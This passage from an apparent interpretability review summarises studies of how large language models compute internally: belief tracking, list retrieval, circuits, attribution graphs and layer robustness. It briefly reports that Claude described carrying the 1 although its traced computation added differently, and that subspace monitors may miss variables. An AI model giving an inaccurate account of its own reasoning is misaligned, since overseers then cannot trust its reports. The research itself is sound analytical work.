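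The study also doesn't establish what this lookback retrieves. Blocking attention from the visibility sentence to earlier sentences suggested that the lookback retrieves the observed character's order label, but Prakash and colleagues present this as speculation.

### How much of the standard the study meets

The study locates every variable of its basic algorithm in the 70-billion-parameter model, at depths that roughly match the order of the algorithm's steps. None of the single-variable studies did as much. The experiments that swap one copy of a label while holding the other fixed also test how the steps connect, which few studies of large models do.

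But each experiment still measures success by the final answer. A stricter, recursive test, which the study doesn't include, would swap Carla's label at layer 25, let the model run, and take the vector at the last token at layer 45. If the algorithm is right, inserting that vector into a new story should select the new story's first drink.

It also doesn't report how often every step works on the same story. Each experiment used 80 cases, all built from templates, that the model answered correctly, so the model's errors (about 5% of the basic stories) remain unexplained. Even a perfect score on 80 cases is compatible with a failure rate of nearly 4%.

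The experiments on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen and the 405-billion-parameter Llama used the same swaps and gave the same overall pattern. This Llama model is far larger than most models in this literature. The researchers lacked the computing power to look for subspaces in either model, so the results show which tokens and layers matter but not how compactly each model stores each variable.

BigToM, an existing benchmark with more varied stories, provides a partial test on new inputs. In one experiment, the correct answer was "almond milk" for the base story and "thrilling plot" for the source story, which was on an unrelated subject. Between layers 33 and 51, replacing the base story's last-token vector with the source story's made the model answer "oat milk", the other option in the base story. After layer 59, the same swap made it answer "thrilling plot". These ranges are close to those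 for the restaurant stories, and it's hard to see how the model could produce "oat milk" without some kind of order label.

Prakash and colleagues call the BigToM evidence preliminary, partly because they couldn't repeat every experiment on that dataset. They also found that the label at the last token occupied a significantly different subspace in the two sets of stories. So the model seems to follow similar steps at similar depths but store the same kind of information in different subspaces. Someone who monitored the subspace found in the restaurant stories could miss the same variable in a BigToM story. It is unclear whether this counts as one algorithm or two similar ones.

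### Retrieval with more than two items

With only two characters, everything is either first or last, which affects the results. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) studied longer lists with a simpler task. The model reads sentences such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" and answers a question about one of the pairs. The paper tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters and compared three ways a model could find the answer.

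Suppose the base prompt says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. The source says that Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asks what Ann loves. Swapping the vector at the last token just before the model retrieves the answer has a different effect under each mechanism:

| Mechanism | What the vector from the source holds | Predicted answer in the base |
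|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second pair | jam |
| Lexical | The name "Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to the word "pie" | pie |

The reflexive mechanism is useful because a transformer processes each token using only that token and the ones before it. To answer "Who loves tea?", the model has to find "Tim". Tim's token comes before "tea", so it can't contain information about tea, and a search for tea can't find it directly. The model instead has to store a pointer to Tim at a later token and follow it to retrieve the name.

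A pointer to "pie" and the retrieved answer "pie" would produce the same output, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues designed a test to distinguish them. They changed the source prompt so that its answer was "cod", a word absent from the base prompt. When they copied the source vector into the base run just before retrieval, the model did not answer "cod", but when they did so one layer later, it did. The later result shows that the model could give an answer missing from the base prompt, so the earlier vector held a pointer with nothing to point to.

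With 20 items in the list, Gemma-2's 2-billion-parameter model relied almost entirely on position for items at the beginning and end. In the middle, the positional mechanism explained only about 20% of its answers. Many of its other answers there were items close to the right position, which suggests that its positional information was approximate. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms helped pick out the exact item. The same pattern appeared across the three model families tested. It matches the earlier finding that a position-only account of Gemma-2 failed mostly for questions about the middle sentences.

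Gur-Arieh and colleagues then combined all three mechanisms in one formula. If a swap makes them point to items $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$, the score for item *i* is

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_R\}$$

The first term is a bell curve centred on the remembered position, whose width $\sigma$ varies along the list. The other two terms each add to the score of a single item. The researchers fitted the weights to the results of about 1.2 million swaps in the small Gemma model, 150 for each of the 8,000 combinations of the three positions.

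A score from 0 to 1 measured how closely the formula's probabilities matched the model's. The full formula scored 0.95 on average. A rule that always picks the exact position scored 0.44, which was worse than the 0.50 for guessing evenly among all the items. Replacing only the bell curve with an exact position lowered the full formula's score to about 0.85.

The formula explains retrieval much better than position alone does, but the researchers fitted it to the average of the 150 results for each combination, so 0.95 doesn't mean that it predicts 95% of individual answers. The formula also describes only one step and explains little about how the model computes the three pointers.

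The mixture also changes with the length of the text. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues inserted filler sentences between the items, the results stayed similar at first, but as the text approached 10,000 tokens, the lexical mechanism weakened and position became almost useless for the first half of the list, except for the first item. They suggest this could explain why language models often overlook information in the middle of long documents.

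The algorithm described in the belief study can be right for stories with two characters but still be incomplete for stories with twenty. Prakash and colleagues tested stories with three characters and found the same two lookbacks, but only in Qwen and only when the characters couldn't see each other. None of their three models could reliably answer questions about the three-character stories with visibility sentences.

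### Moving an intermediate result to another task

Researchers can also check what an intermediate state holds by copying it into a task where it should be the final answer. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) did this in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, testing Llama-3.1-8B on questions such as "what month is six months after August?" They found that the model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February.

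DAS interventions at the last token could change the month or the number of months with an IIA above 95% just before the MLP in layer 18. Just after the MLP, the IIA for the month was about 80 points lower, and the result had become easy to change. This pattern would be expected if the MLP combines the two inputs, and it is unusually clear evidence about the order of steps.

The researchers then copied the state holding the result of a months question into an ordinary addition prompt. The model gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and never gave a month. When the model had answered the months question incorrectly, as with "twenty months after October", copying the state still produced the correct sum in 63% of cases. In those cases the model had added correctly and then failed to convert the sum into a month.

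Llama arranges the months in a circle where it first processes them, but unlike the small modular-addition networks, it doesn't use the circle to add.

### A toy model and pretrained models on the same problem

The months result compares networks with very different training. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied a small trained transformer and pretrained models on the same type of problem, predicting sequences from hidden Markov models.

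A hidden Markov model has an unobserved state that changes at random from one step to the next with fixed probabilities. At each step, it also produces a visible symbol at random. For example, the hidden state could be the weather, and the visible symbol could be whether a colleague brings an umbrella. The best way to predict the next symbol from past ones is to keep a running estimate of the hidden state. A simpler method looks only at the last few symbols.

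The toy model was a one-layer transformer with a single attention head, a 64-dimensional residual stream and 256 neurons. Dai and colleagues trained it on sequences from one hidden Markov model with three states and three symbols. Its attention concentrated on a few recent symbols, and a linear probe *R* could decode the window of recent symbols from the model's state after attention.

The researchers then calculated the best linear rule, $W_{\text{th}}$, for predicting the next symbol from a window of eight. If the network uses this rule, its output matrix $W$ should be close to $W_{\text{th}}R$, where $R$ extracts the window and $W_{\text{th}}$ applies the rule. The two matrices were almost identical, and the match leveled off at windows of about six symbols. This evidence comes from comparing weights, not from interventions, but it accounts for both steps of a very small network.

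Dai and colleagues tested 12 pretrained models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 75 hidden Markov models. These varied in the randomness of the hidden changes (five levels), the randomness of the symbols (five levels) and the number of symbols (three levels). The pretrained models had no further training and had to infer the probabilities from the sequence in the prompt. Given a long enough sequence, their predictions usually approached the best possible ones, but no single algorithm matched the models' predictions in every setting and at every length.

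The comparison ruled out Baum–Welch, a well-known method that repeatedly re-estimates the hidden model's probabilities, because it did well on short sequences, where the language models still did poorly. Three classes of algorithm remained: linear rules on a recent window, non-linear rules on a recent window, and spectral methods, which track the hidden state using statistics on pairs and triples of symbols. Dai and colleagues proved that transformers can implement all three, so we can't tell from the architecture alone which one a model uses.

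One study examined the internal state of Qwen-3-1.7B, a 28-layer model, on two kinds of sequence. In one, the hidden state behind the symbols changed slowly and the symbols were noisy, so good predictions required a long memory. In the other, the latest symbol nearly revealed the hidden state. The study used probes to look for the quantities each candidate algorithm would compute, then swapped the corresponding parts of the model's internal state between sequences.

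In the sequences that needed a long memory, a probe could already decode the best estimate of the hidden state from layers 0 to 2. Swapping the whole vector in those layers had no useful effect on the prediction, but swapping it in later layers did. Later layers evidently bypassed the early swapped vector, perhaps by using the earlier symbols, which the swap left unchanged.

In both kinds of sequence, a probe could also read the prediction of the simplest rule, which uses only the latest symbol. Changing that prediction affected the output only where the latest symbol was enough to predict well. In OLMo-2-1B, which was worse at the task, a probe could read the hidden-state estimate accurately, but even swapping whole vectors failed.

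Among the candidate algorithms, rules that use a recent window of symbols had the strongest causal effect across the two kinds of sequence. Dai and colleagues conclude that pretrained models use something like these rules, even where a longer memory would give better predictions. The causal evidence for this is limited, because the test of the window rules changed only their output, the predicted scores for the next symbol. It therefore has the same weakness as swapping a finished answer. The weights that the rule learns from the prompt are a more revealing intermediate step, but the main evidence for them comes from a probe.

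The contrast between the small and large models comes partly from their tasks as well as their sizes. The toy model was trained on only one hidden Markov model and could memorize its probabilities, while the pretrained models had to infer the probabilities from each prompt. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the toy model's task was arguably easier. A fairer comparison would train small transformers on many hidden Markov models, so that they too had to learn from the prompt. If those transformers also mixed several algorithms, much of the apparent gap between toy and pretrained models would come from the task.

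### Following an outside answer to the output

A model that uses tools has to combine a tool's output with the answer it would have given without the tool. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, give the example of a calculator that returns 137 for 4 × 28 + 15 instead of 127. They traced how such wrong answers affect a model's output, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and divided the process into four stages.

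First, the model has to treat the number as a candidate answer. Llama adopted the number in 86% of cases, but in only 33% when the prompt said it belonged to an unrelated problem. Second, the model promotes the candidate. When Llama's intermediate states were converted directly into outputs, its most common wrong answer was already the top choice on 48% of problems. Showing that answer in the prompt raised the share to 98%, mostly by strengthening the wrong answer, with little weakening of the right one.

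The last two stages move the candidate's influence to the position where the model writes its answer and combine it with the model's existing preferences. Swapping the state at the number had a larger effect than swapping it at the answer position in early layers, and a smaller one in late layers. The two effects crossed 79% of the way through Llama and 81% of the way through Qwen. Blocking attention to the number in Llama's layers 20 to 28 removed most of the number's effect, while blocking attention to a random token did almost nothing. A similar range of depths, measured as a share of all layers, worked in seven models.

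Even so, swapping the state at the answer position reversed the model's preference on only 19% of the 108 Llama problems, which the researchers had chosen because the model's behavior differed between candidates. Many of the wrong answers already had strong support before the tool's report, so removing the report's influence often wasn't enough to change the preference. Which locations matter also depends on the task. When the answer was a list of numbers copied through a longer prompt, blocking the original location removed only 2.5% of the effect in Llama, because the model could read from later copies.

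These experiments trace a route through the network by showing where the candidate's influence is strongest at each depth, but a route is less specific than an algorithm. A researcher can swap the values of the belief study's variables to get a particular new answer, but "promotion" and "transport" have no such values. A rival account with different computations along the same route could fit the results equally well.

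The causal tests were more decisive about information that the model doesn't use. If the correct answer is 127, checking the last digit can rule out 138 but not 137. In both Llama-3.1-8B and Google's Gemma-4-E4B, a probe could identify which wrong answers would pass this check. Pushing Gemma's state along the corresponding direction changed its preference at least four times as much as pushing it in a random direction. In Llama, the push had no more effect than a random one at any layer tested.

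The models' behavior shows a similar split. When Kawada and Kellis asked Qwen3-32B to check invalid solutions to logic puzzles, it rejected every one, but it adopted all of them when it had to solve the same puzzles with those solutions in the prompt.

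## Circuits and attribution graphs, and how far they carry over between models

Most research on circuits in language models has traced routes through the network, not algorithms. Researchers usually look for a circuit by replacing the output of each attention head or MLP with its output on another prompt, and keeping the components whose replacement changes the answer most. They then run the circuit on its own, with everything outside it replaced, and compute a score called faithfulness:

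$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here *m* measures performance on the task, *M* is the intact model, *C* is the circuit, and ∅ is the model with every component replaced. If the right answer leads by 5 points in the intact model, 1 in the fully replaced model and 4 in the circuit, faithfulness is (4 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.75.

A score near 1 shows which components are enough for the task, but researchers could get that score without knowing what any component does. To explain what each component computes, researchers have to predict how it will behave on inputs they haven't tried.

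### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Small

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) was one of the first detailed attempts at both. It studied how GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, handles the task later used in the benchmark for finding variables. In a typical example, Mary and John go to a store, John gives a drink to someone, and the model should name Mary. The model gives the right name a higher probability than the other name in 99.3% of these sentences. A simple algorithm could do the task by finding the names, discarding the one that appears twice, and outputting the other.

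Working backwards from the output with path patching, they found 26 heads that do most of the task. The main ones work in this order:

1. At the second "John", some heads look back to the first "John" or the word after it, and record where it was.
2. Heads in the middle layers copy this record to the last token.
3. Later heads at the last token look back at the names, avoid the recorded position, and copy "Mary" to the output.

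The record in step 1 could have held the repeated name or its position, so Wang and colleagues changed one at a time. Changing only the position reduced the model's preference for "Mary" at least 88% as much as replacing the output of the step 2 heads did. Changing only the name had less than 8% of that effect. This suggests what the step 2 heads compute, as well as which heads matter: they pass on mainly the position of the repeated name.

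The explanation also suggested a way to confuse the model. If it relies on noticing the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. Adding the sentence "Mary had a good day" made the model prefer the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%, while an extra mention of John left the rate at 0.4%. (Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.)

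On its own, the circuit kept 87% of the model's preference for the right name. A stricter test compared the circuit's preference with the whole model's after the same heads were removed from both. The two preferences stayed close when the heads were chosen at random or were all of one type. But when a search chose heads to make the difference as large as possible, it reached 3.09, compared with an original preference of 3.56. The circuit was therefore incomplete, even though it included backup heads that take over only when others stop working.

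The explanation also left out the MLPs, and the model can't do the task if researchers disable every MLP after the first layer. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 Medium, the next size up, some of the heads that directly affected the output didn't attend to either name, which put part of the explanation in doubt for a model that still has well under a billion parameters.

### Multiple choice in a 70-billion-parameter model

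Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, tried the same approach on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 80 layers and 5,120 attention heads. They chose multiple-choice exam questions, partly because smaller models can't do the task. The 70-billion-parameter model picked the correct letter 68% of the time, while the 7-billion-parameter version did so 26% of the time, about the same as guessing. They studied only how Chinchilla gets from the text of the right option to its letter, not how it determines which option is right.

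Finding the relevant components was fairly easy because each component adds its output to the residual stream. This let Lieberum and colleagues calculate how much each one directly raised the score for the right letter without running separate experiments. Just 45 components, 32 attention heads and 13 MLPs, accounted for 80% of the total positive contribution. Copying their outputs from one prompt into another recovered most of the model's performance.

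The most interesting were the "correct letter" heads, which attend from the last token to the correct label and copy it. Other heads determine where they attend by moving information from the text of the correct option to the last token. Lieberum and colleagues compressed the vectors that determine where the correct letter heads attend to three dimensions without reducing the heads' performance. This result is only modestly impressive because there were only four labels, and any four points fit in three dimensions.

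They guessed that these dimensions stood for "the Nth item in a list". If so, the compressed heads should work just as well when the labels are random letters, such as O, E, B and P, instead of A, B, C and D. But with random letters they recovered only a third to half of the loss. Changing the punctuation or removing the introductory line made little difference. When the labels were numbers, Chinchilla did the task badly and these heads seemed to contribute nothing.

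The heads use some general information about position and some that seems specific to the letters A to D. This resembles the later finding that a subspace for the correct option's position worked much better with letter labels than with digits. Lieberum and colleagues also summarized the heads as a short program, but warned that it omits details likely to matter for labels such as 1, 2, C and D.

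The methods for finding components worked on thousands of heads, so the size of the model was not the main difficulty here. The researchers had more trouble interpreting a few of those heads.

### How an attribution graph is built

Heads and MLPs are hard to interpret partly because each one does many unrelated jobs. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic method that replaces the MLPs with smaller parts whose meanings people can usually recognize. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of how these parts affect one another on a single prompt. The researchers applied the method to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model.

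**1. Train a replacement.** The replacement is a cross-layer transcoder, a large set of features that learns to reproduce the MLPs' outputs. For Haiku, the largest had 30 million features. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one. In symbols, the activations $a^\ell$ of the features at layer $\ell$ and the reconstructed MLP output $\hat{y}^\ell$ are

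$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell x^\ell), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell} a^{\ell'}$$

where $x^\ell$ is the residual stream and JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. Training penalizes reconstruction errors and also penalizes active features, so that only about a hundred features are active at each token.

**2. Add error terms.** When the features replaced the MLPs in the 18-layer model, the next token matched the original model's choice on 50% of test prompts. The test used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Small errors can build up from layer to layer, so for each prompt the researchers calculate the features' error at every layer and token, then add it back as a fixed correction.

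**3. Freeze attention.** They record each attention head's attention pattern on this prompt and hold it fixed, along with the factors that rescale the stream at each layer. Each feature's effect on a later one is then its activation multiplied by a fixed weight, and these effects add up. If three earlier features contribute 0.8, 0.5 and −0.2 to a later one, its input is 1.1, which is enough to activate it if its threshold is 1.

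The fourth step is to simplify the graph, since even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. Removing the less influential parts typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behavior explained by about 20%. The researchers then label the features and group similar ones.

**5.** Researchers test the graph on the original model by strengthening or suppressing a feature and checking whether the other features and the output change as the graph predicts.

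The fifth step is essential because the second guarantees that the graph reproduces the original output exactly. Even a transcoder that had learned nothing would match, since the error terms would make up the whole difference. The error terms also have no inputs in the graph, so the graph can't show where their contributions come from. Ameisen and colleagues report that the results of the interventions generally agreed qualitatively with the graphs, with some deviations.

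Attribution graphs have another gap because they freeze attention. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Locate, Steer, and Improve* that an attention head has one part that determines where to look and another that determines what to copy. An attribution graph covers only the copying. When the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", for example, the graph shows paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to the answer, but "National" seems to have almost no effect. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" mainly influences where the heads look.

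This is a serious limitation for the kinds of computation discussed so far. In the belief stories, the important step was matching a stored label to find the right drink, and that match determines where a head attends. A graph with frozen attention could show the head copying "coffee" but not how it found the right drink.

### A two-step question and a sum

Anthropic's companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku applies the method to the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

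This is strong evidence that the model uses the state as an intermediate step. As in an interchange intervention, the change is predicted to produce a specific answer, and here that answer appears nowhere in the prompt. The graph also shows a more direct route from Dallas to Austin that bypasses Texas. The two-step algorithm is therefore only part of the computation, and would fail a strict test requiring that no other paths contribute.

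The graph for 36 + 59 shows Claude adding differently from the method taught in school. One path estimates the sum, while another uses the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described carrying the 1. If other models add in a similar way, that could help explain why the benchmark for finding variables had so little success with the carry.

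The researchers say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Each graph covers only one prompt, so the Dallas example doesn't show how often Claude uses the intermediate step for other cities.

Other groups can now check the method on models with public weights. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library for this but described the graphs as only partially revealing a model's steps. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts the graphs, has published replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind.

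### Helices and heuristics

Researchers have also proposed two competing explanations of how open models do addition. In 2025 Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed that models with around 6 to 8 billion parameters represent numbers on a helix. One coordinate increases with the number, and the others go around circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. On the circle with period 10, for example, 36 and 46 have the same position. In their account, the model then combines the helices for *a* and *b* into one for *a* + *b*, much like the Clock algorithm in small networks. As evidence, they replaced internal states with points on a fitted helix and found that these points preserved much of the states' original effect.

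Nikankin and colleagues instead describe a collection of heuristics. In their account, individual MLP neurons respond to simple patterns, such as a result that falls in a certain range or ends in a certain digit. Each neuron raises the scores of all answers that fit its pattern. Together, the neurons can make the right answer score highest, even though no single neuron computes the sum.

The helix and heuristics accounts may conflict less than they seem to. A neuron that responds whenever the sum ends in 5 has a response with period 10, which it could get from the helix. A neuron that responds to a range of numbers could use the helix coordinate that increases with the number. The model would then store numbers as a helix, and its MLPs would apply heuristics to that representation. The two paths that Claude uses for 36 + 59 are compatible with both accounts.

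The disagreement is about whether the model combines the two numbers with one general operation or with many separate patterns. Finding a helix for the sum can't settle this, just as finding the sum on a circle couldn't distinguish Clock from Pizza. Kantamneni and Tegmark didn't isolate exactly how the MLPs combine the two helices, so that step of the algorithm is still uncertain.

### A workspace in the middle layers

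A model can use a word in its reasoning without writing it, as with "Texas". In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues presented a method for finding such words. The method identifies the internal representations that a model is ready to express at any point, and the researchers call the space these representations occupy the J-space. They compare it to the global workspace in neuroscience, a theory in which a small amount of information becomes available to many processes in the brain. In their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop that theory, place the J-space in a band of intermediate layers.

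The work includes interventions as well as decoding. According to Anthropic, blocking Claude's access to the J-space removed its more complex cognitive abilities but left ordinary conversation intact. Fluent speech, simple factual recall and correct grammar mostly don't involve this space. Anthropic also reports that once "France" is active there, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent.

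The France result is more relevant to a layer-by-layer algorithm, because a variable should be available to whichever step uses it next. Blocking the whole space shows only that complex tasks depend on something in it, not which variables the model computes there, in what order, or from what inputs. A stricter test would change "Dallas" in the J-space and check whether "Texas" changes at a later layer, before looking at the answer.

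The method may also miss some variables. It looks for things the model could express in words, and a model might have no natural word for "the label of the second container", even if it needs that label to answer a question.

### One task can need several circuits

Wang and colleagues found a single circuit for their sentences, as most such studies do. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, point out that the usual method always produces one circuit, because it averages each connection's importance over all the prompts. If the model uses different mechanisms for different prompts, the averaged circuit can be a mixture of them.

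High faithfulness doesn't show that a circuit represents a single mechanism. One experiment tested this in Llama-3.1-8B by mixing two unrelated tasks. A circuit for addition had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition but −0.17 on a task about which object is in which box. The box circuit scored 0.60 on its own task and 0.12 on addition. A circuit found on an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, and only 2% of its connections came from neither of the original circuits.

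Rai and colleagues then compared variants of the same task. In sentences like the one about Mary and John, for example, they changed the number of people or the grammar, among other features. They found a circuit for each variant using 600 prompts, then tested it on 200 prompts from another variant. They compared 136 pairs of variants across four tasks and three models.

| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
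|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Objects in boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All tasks | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Only 43 of the 136 pairs transferred in both directions. That total mostly reflects the box task, which provided 101 of the pairs, and the indirect-object results were worse. Transfer in only one direction is ambiguous, because the more general circuit could contain the other mechanism or merely overlap with it.

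In the box task, a circuit's faithfulness depended heavily on the item's position. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first item had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. This fits the earlier evidence that models use different mixtures of mechanisms at different positions in a list.

The variation also appears in GPT-2 Small, the smallest of the three models. None of its seven pairs of indirect-object variants transferred in both directions, compared with one of seven in Llama and two of seven in Qwen, which are both over 50 times larger. Its best-known circuit was therefore no more general than its counterparts in the larger models.

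### Predicting a larger model's circuit from a smaller one

A circuit from a smaller model might show where to look in a larger one if both use similar components for a task. In *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained a map that uses the importance of each head and MLP in a smaller model to predict the importance of those in a larger one. Training adjusts the map so that keeping the components it predicts to be important preserves the larger model's output.

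The best results came from Llama-3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. The researchers trained the map on five tasks and tested it on a sixth. The score averages faithfulness over circuits of different sizes.

| Task | Random map | Direct search in the larger model | Prediction from the smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Multiple choice | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
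| Addition | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Subtraction | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| Science questions, easy | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Science questions, hard | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.44 |

The prediction beats the direct search on average only because of arithmetic, where the direct search did little or no better than a random map. On the other four tasks, the direct search averaged 0.44 and the prediction 0.41. The prediction's average is still well above 0.25, even though the map was built without data from the task it was predicting.

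Predictions got worse as the difference in model size increased, and they were much worse for Qwen2.5 models. Shao and colleagues suggest that both size and architecture affect transfer. Their results also concern only which components matter, so a head in the larger model could be in the predicted place but perform a somewhat different computation.

### Attention design compared with size

In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) argues that the design of the attention heads predicts how concentrated a circuit is better than model size does. In standard attention, each head has its own matrices for what it matches and copies, while in grouped-query attention, which many recent models use to save memory, several heads share some of these matrices. Venkatesh compared three Pythia models, which use standard attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. The table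 shows how many heads Venkatesh had to disable to cause 80% of the possible damage on each task.

| Model | Indirect object | Repeated sequences | Recalling facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 0.16 billion | 5 | over 20 | 135 |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 1 | 6 | 1 |

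(The smallest Pythia model can't do the repeated-sequence task, so its result there means little. For the smallest Qwen model on facts, the text of the paper gives eight heads and its table gives one.)

On every task, all three Qwen models needed fewer heads than any of the Pythia models, regardless of size. But the families also differ in their training data and methods, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of attention design. Venkatesh acknowledges this and says that doing so would require matched models trained with and without grouped attention.

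The counts are also hard to compare. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, 28 heads share four sets of matrices, so disabling one set affects seven heads. In the two larger Qwen models, the most important head for both names and facts was in the first layer. Disabling a head that early could damage many kinds of processing, and a head that every task needs doesn't explain how the model does any particular one. Venkatesh's control, disabling a random head in a middle layer, doesn't address this problem.

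He also suggests that grouped attention makes circuits more stable across inputs. Rai and colleagues' results don't support that as a general rule, since only 14 of the 60 pairs they tested in Qwen2.5-7B transferred in both directions.

### Similar early layers and different late ones

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared the internal states of 14 models on 800 questions about mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. They scored each pair of models from 0 to 1 on how closely the two agreed about which questions were similar. They divided each model at the layer where a probe could first predict whether its answer would be correct. The average score was 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it. They conclude that explanations of how models process their input should carry over between models, but explanations of their reasoning probably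 won't.

This evidence is weaker than it appears. Models with random weights had an average similarity of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained models, so a high score can come from the architecture alone. The paper also reports a similarity of 0.917 for deep layers in another analysis, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274. And because the comparison involves no intervention, it can't show whether two models use the same algorithm. They could take the same steps but score lower because they differ in what else they store.

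At least some multi-step explanations do carry over between models. In the belief study, swaps gave the same overall pattern in Qwen and Llama models, including in the second half of the network. The mixture of three retrieval mechanisms also appeared across model families.

These results don't suggest that size itself is the main obstacle. Interpretations were already incomplete in GPT-2 Small, where variants of a task also needed different circuits. In Chinchilla, researchers could find the important components but couldn't fully explain what a handful of them represented. Size still limits how many explanations researchers can test, because searching a larger model takes more compute and only larger models can do some tasks. Shao and colleagues note that most direct searches for circuits have used models with about 8 billion parameters or fewer, so there are few cases for judging what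 changes in larger models.

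## How large models use their depth

In a layer-by-layer algorithm, different layers do different work in a particular order. But large models often keep working when researchers remove some layers or change their order, so the layers may be less specialized and less dependent on order than the term "algorithm" implies.

### Removing and reordering layers

The simplest experiment is to delete one layer and leave the rest unchanged. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that only the first layer was crucial, and that deleting any other layer barely affected how well the model predicted text. Researchers had already seen the same pattern in image networks that, like transformers, add each layer's output to a running sum.

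Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted layers and swapped neighboring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Changing the first layer severely damaged performance, but after other changes the models kept 72 to 95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next token. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one. The residual stream helps explain this robustness, because if layer 20 is missing, layer 21 still receives everything that layers 1 to 19 added to the stream.

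Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, changed whole blocks of middle layers at once, mainly in the 32-layer Llama 2 7B, without any retraining. From most to least harmful, the changes were:

1. replacing every layer in the block with a copy of the model's central layer
2. skipping the block
3. running its layers side by side on the same input and averaging the results
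4. running its layers in reverse
5. running them in random order
6. running them side by side, averaging, and feeding the result back in, three times over

Replacing the middle layers with copies of one layer hurt performance more than removing them, which is good evidence that the middle layers do different things. Their order also matters, but less. Running them in random order worked better than running them in reverse, perhaps because a random order leaves some pairs of layers in their original sequence.

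Order mattered most for mathematics and reasoning. Running layers side by side lowered scores gradually on most benchmarks, but sharply on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Most words in ordinary text take little computation to predict, so a model could predict text well on average even if the experiment had destroyed its capacity for multi-step reasoning. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) found a similar split by removing layers. Early layers mattered most for retrieval and for judging how likely a text is, while middle and deep layers were essential for reasoning and for generating text.

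### How much later layers build on earlier ones

A model could need all its layers without the later ones building on the earlier ones. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tested this mostly on Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, using ten GSM8K problems. They skipped one layer and measured how much this changed what each later layer added to the residual stream. If layer $l$ normally adds $\Delta_l$, and adds $\bar\Delta_l$ when the earlier layer is missing, the relative change is

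$$\frac{\lVert \Delta_l - \bar\Delta_l \rVert}{\lVert \Delta_l \rVert}$$

A value near 0 means that layer *l* adds almost the same thing either way.

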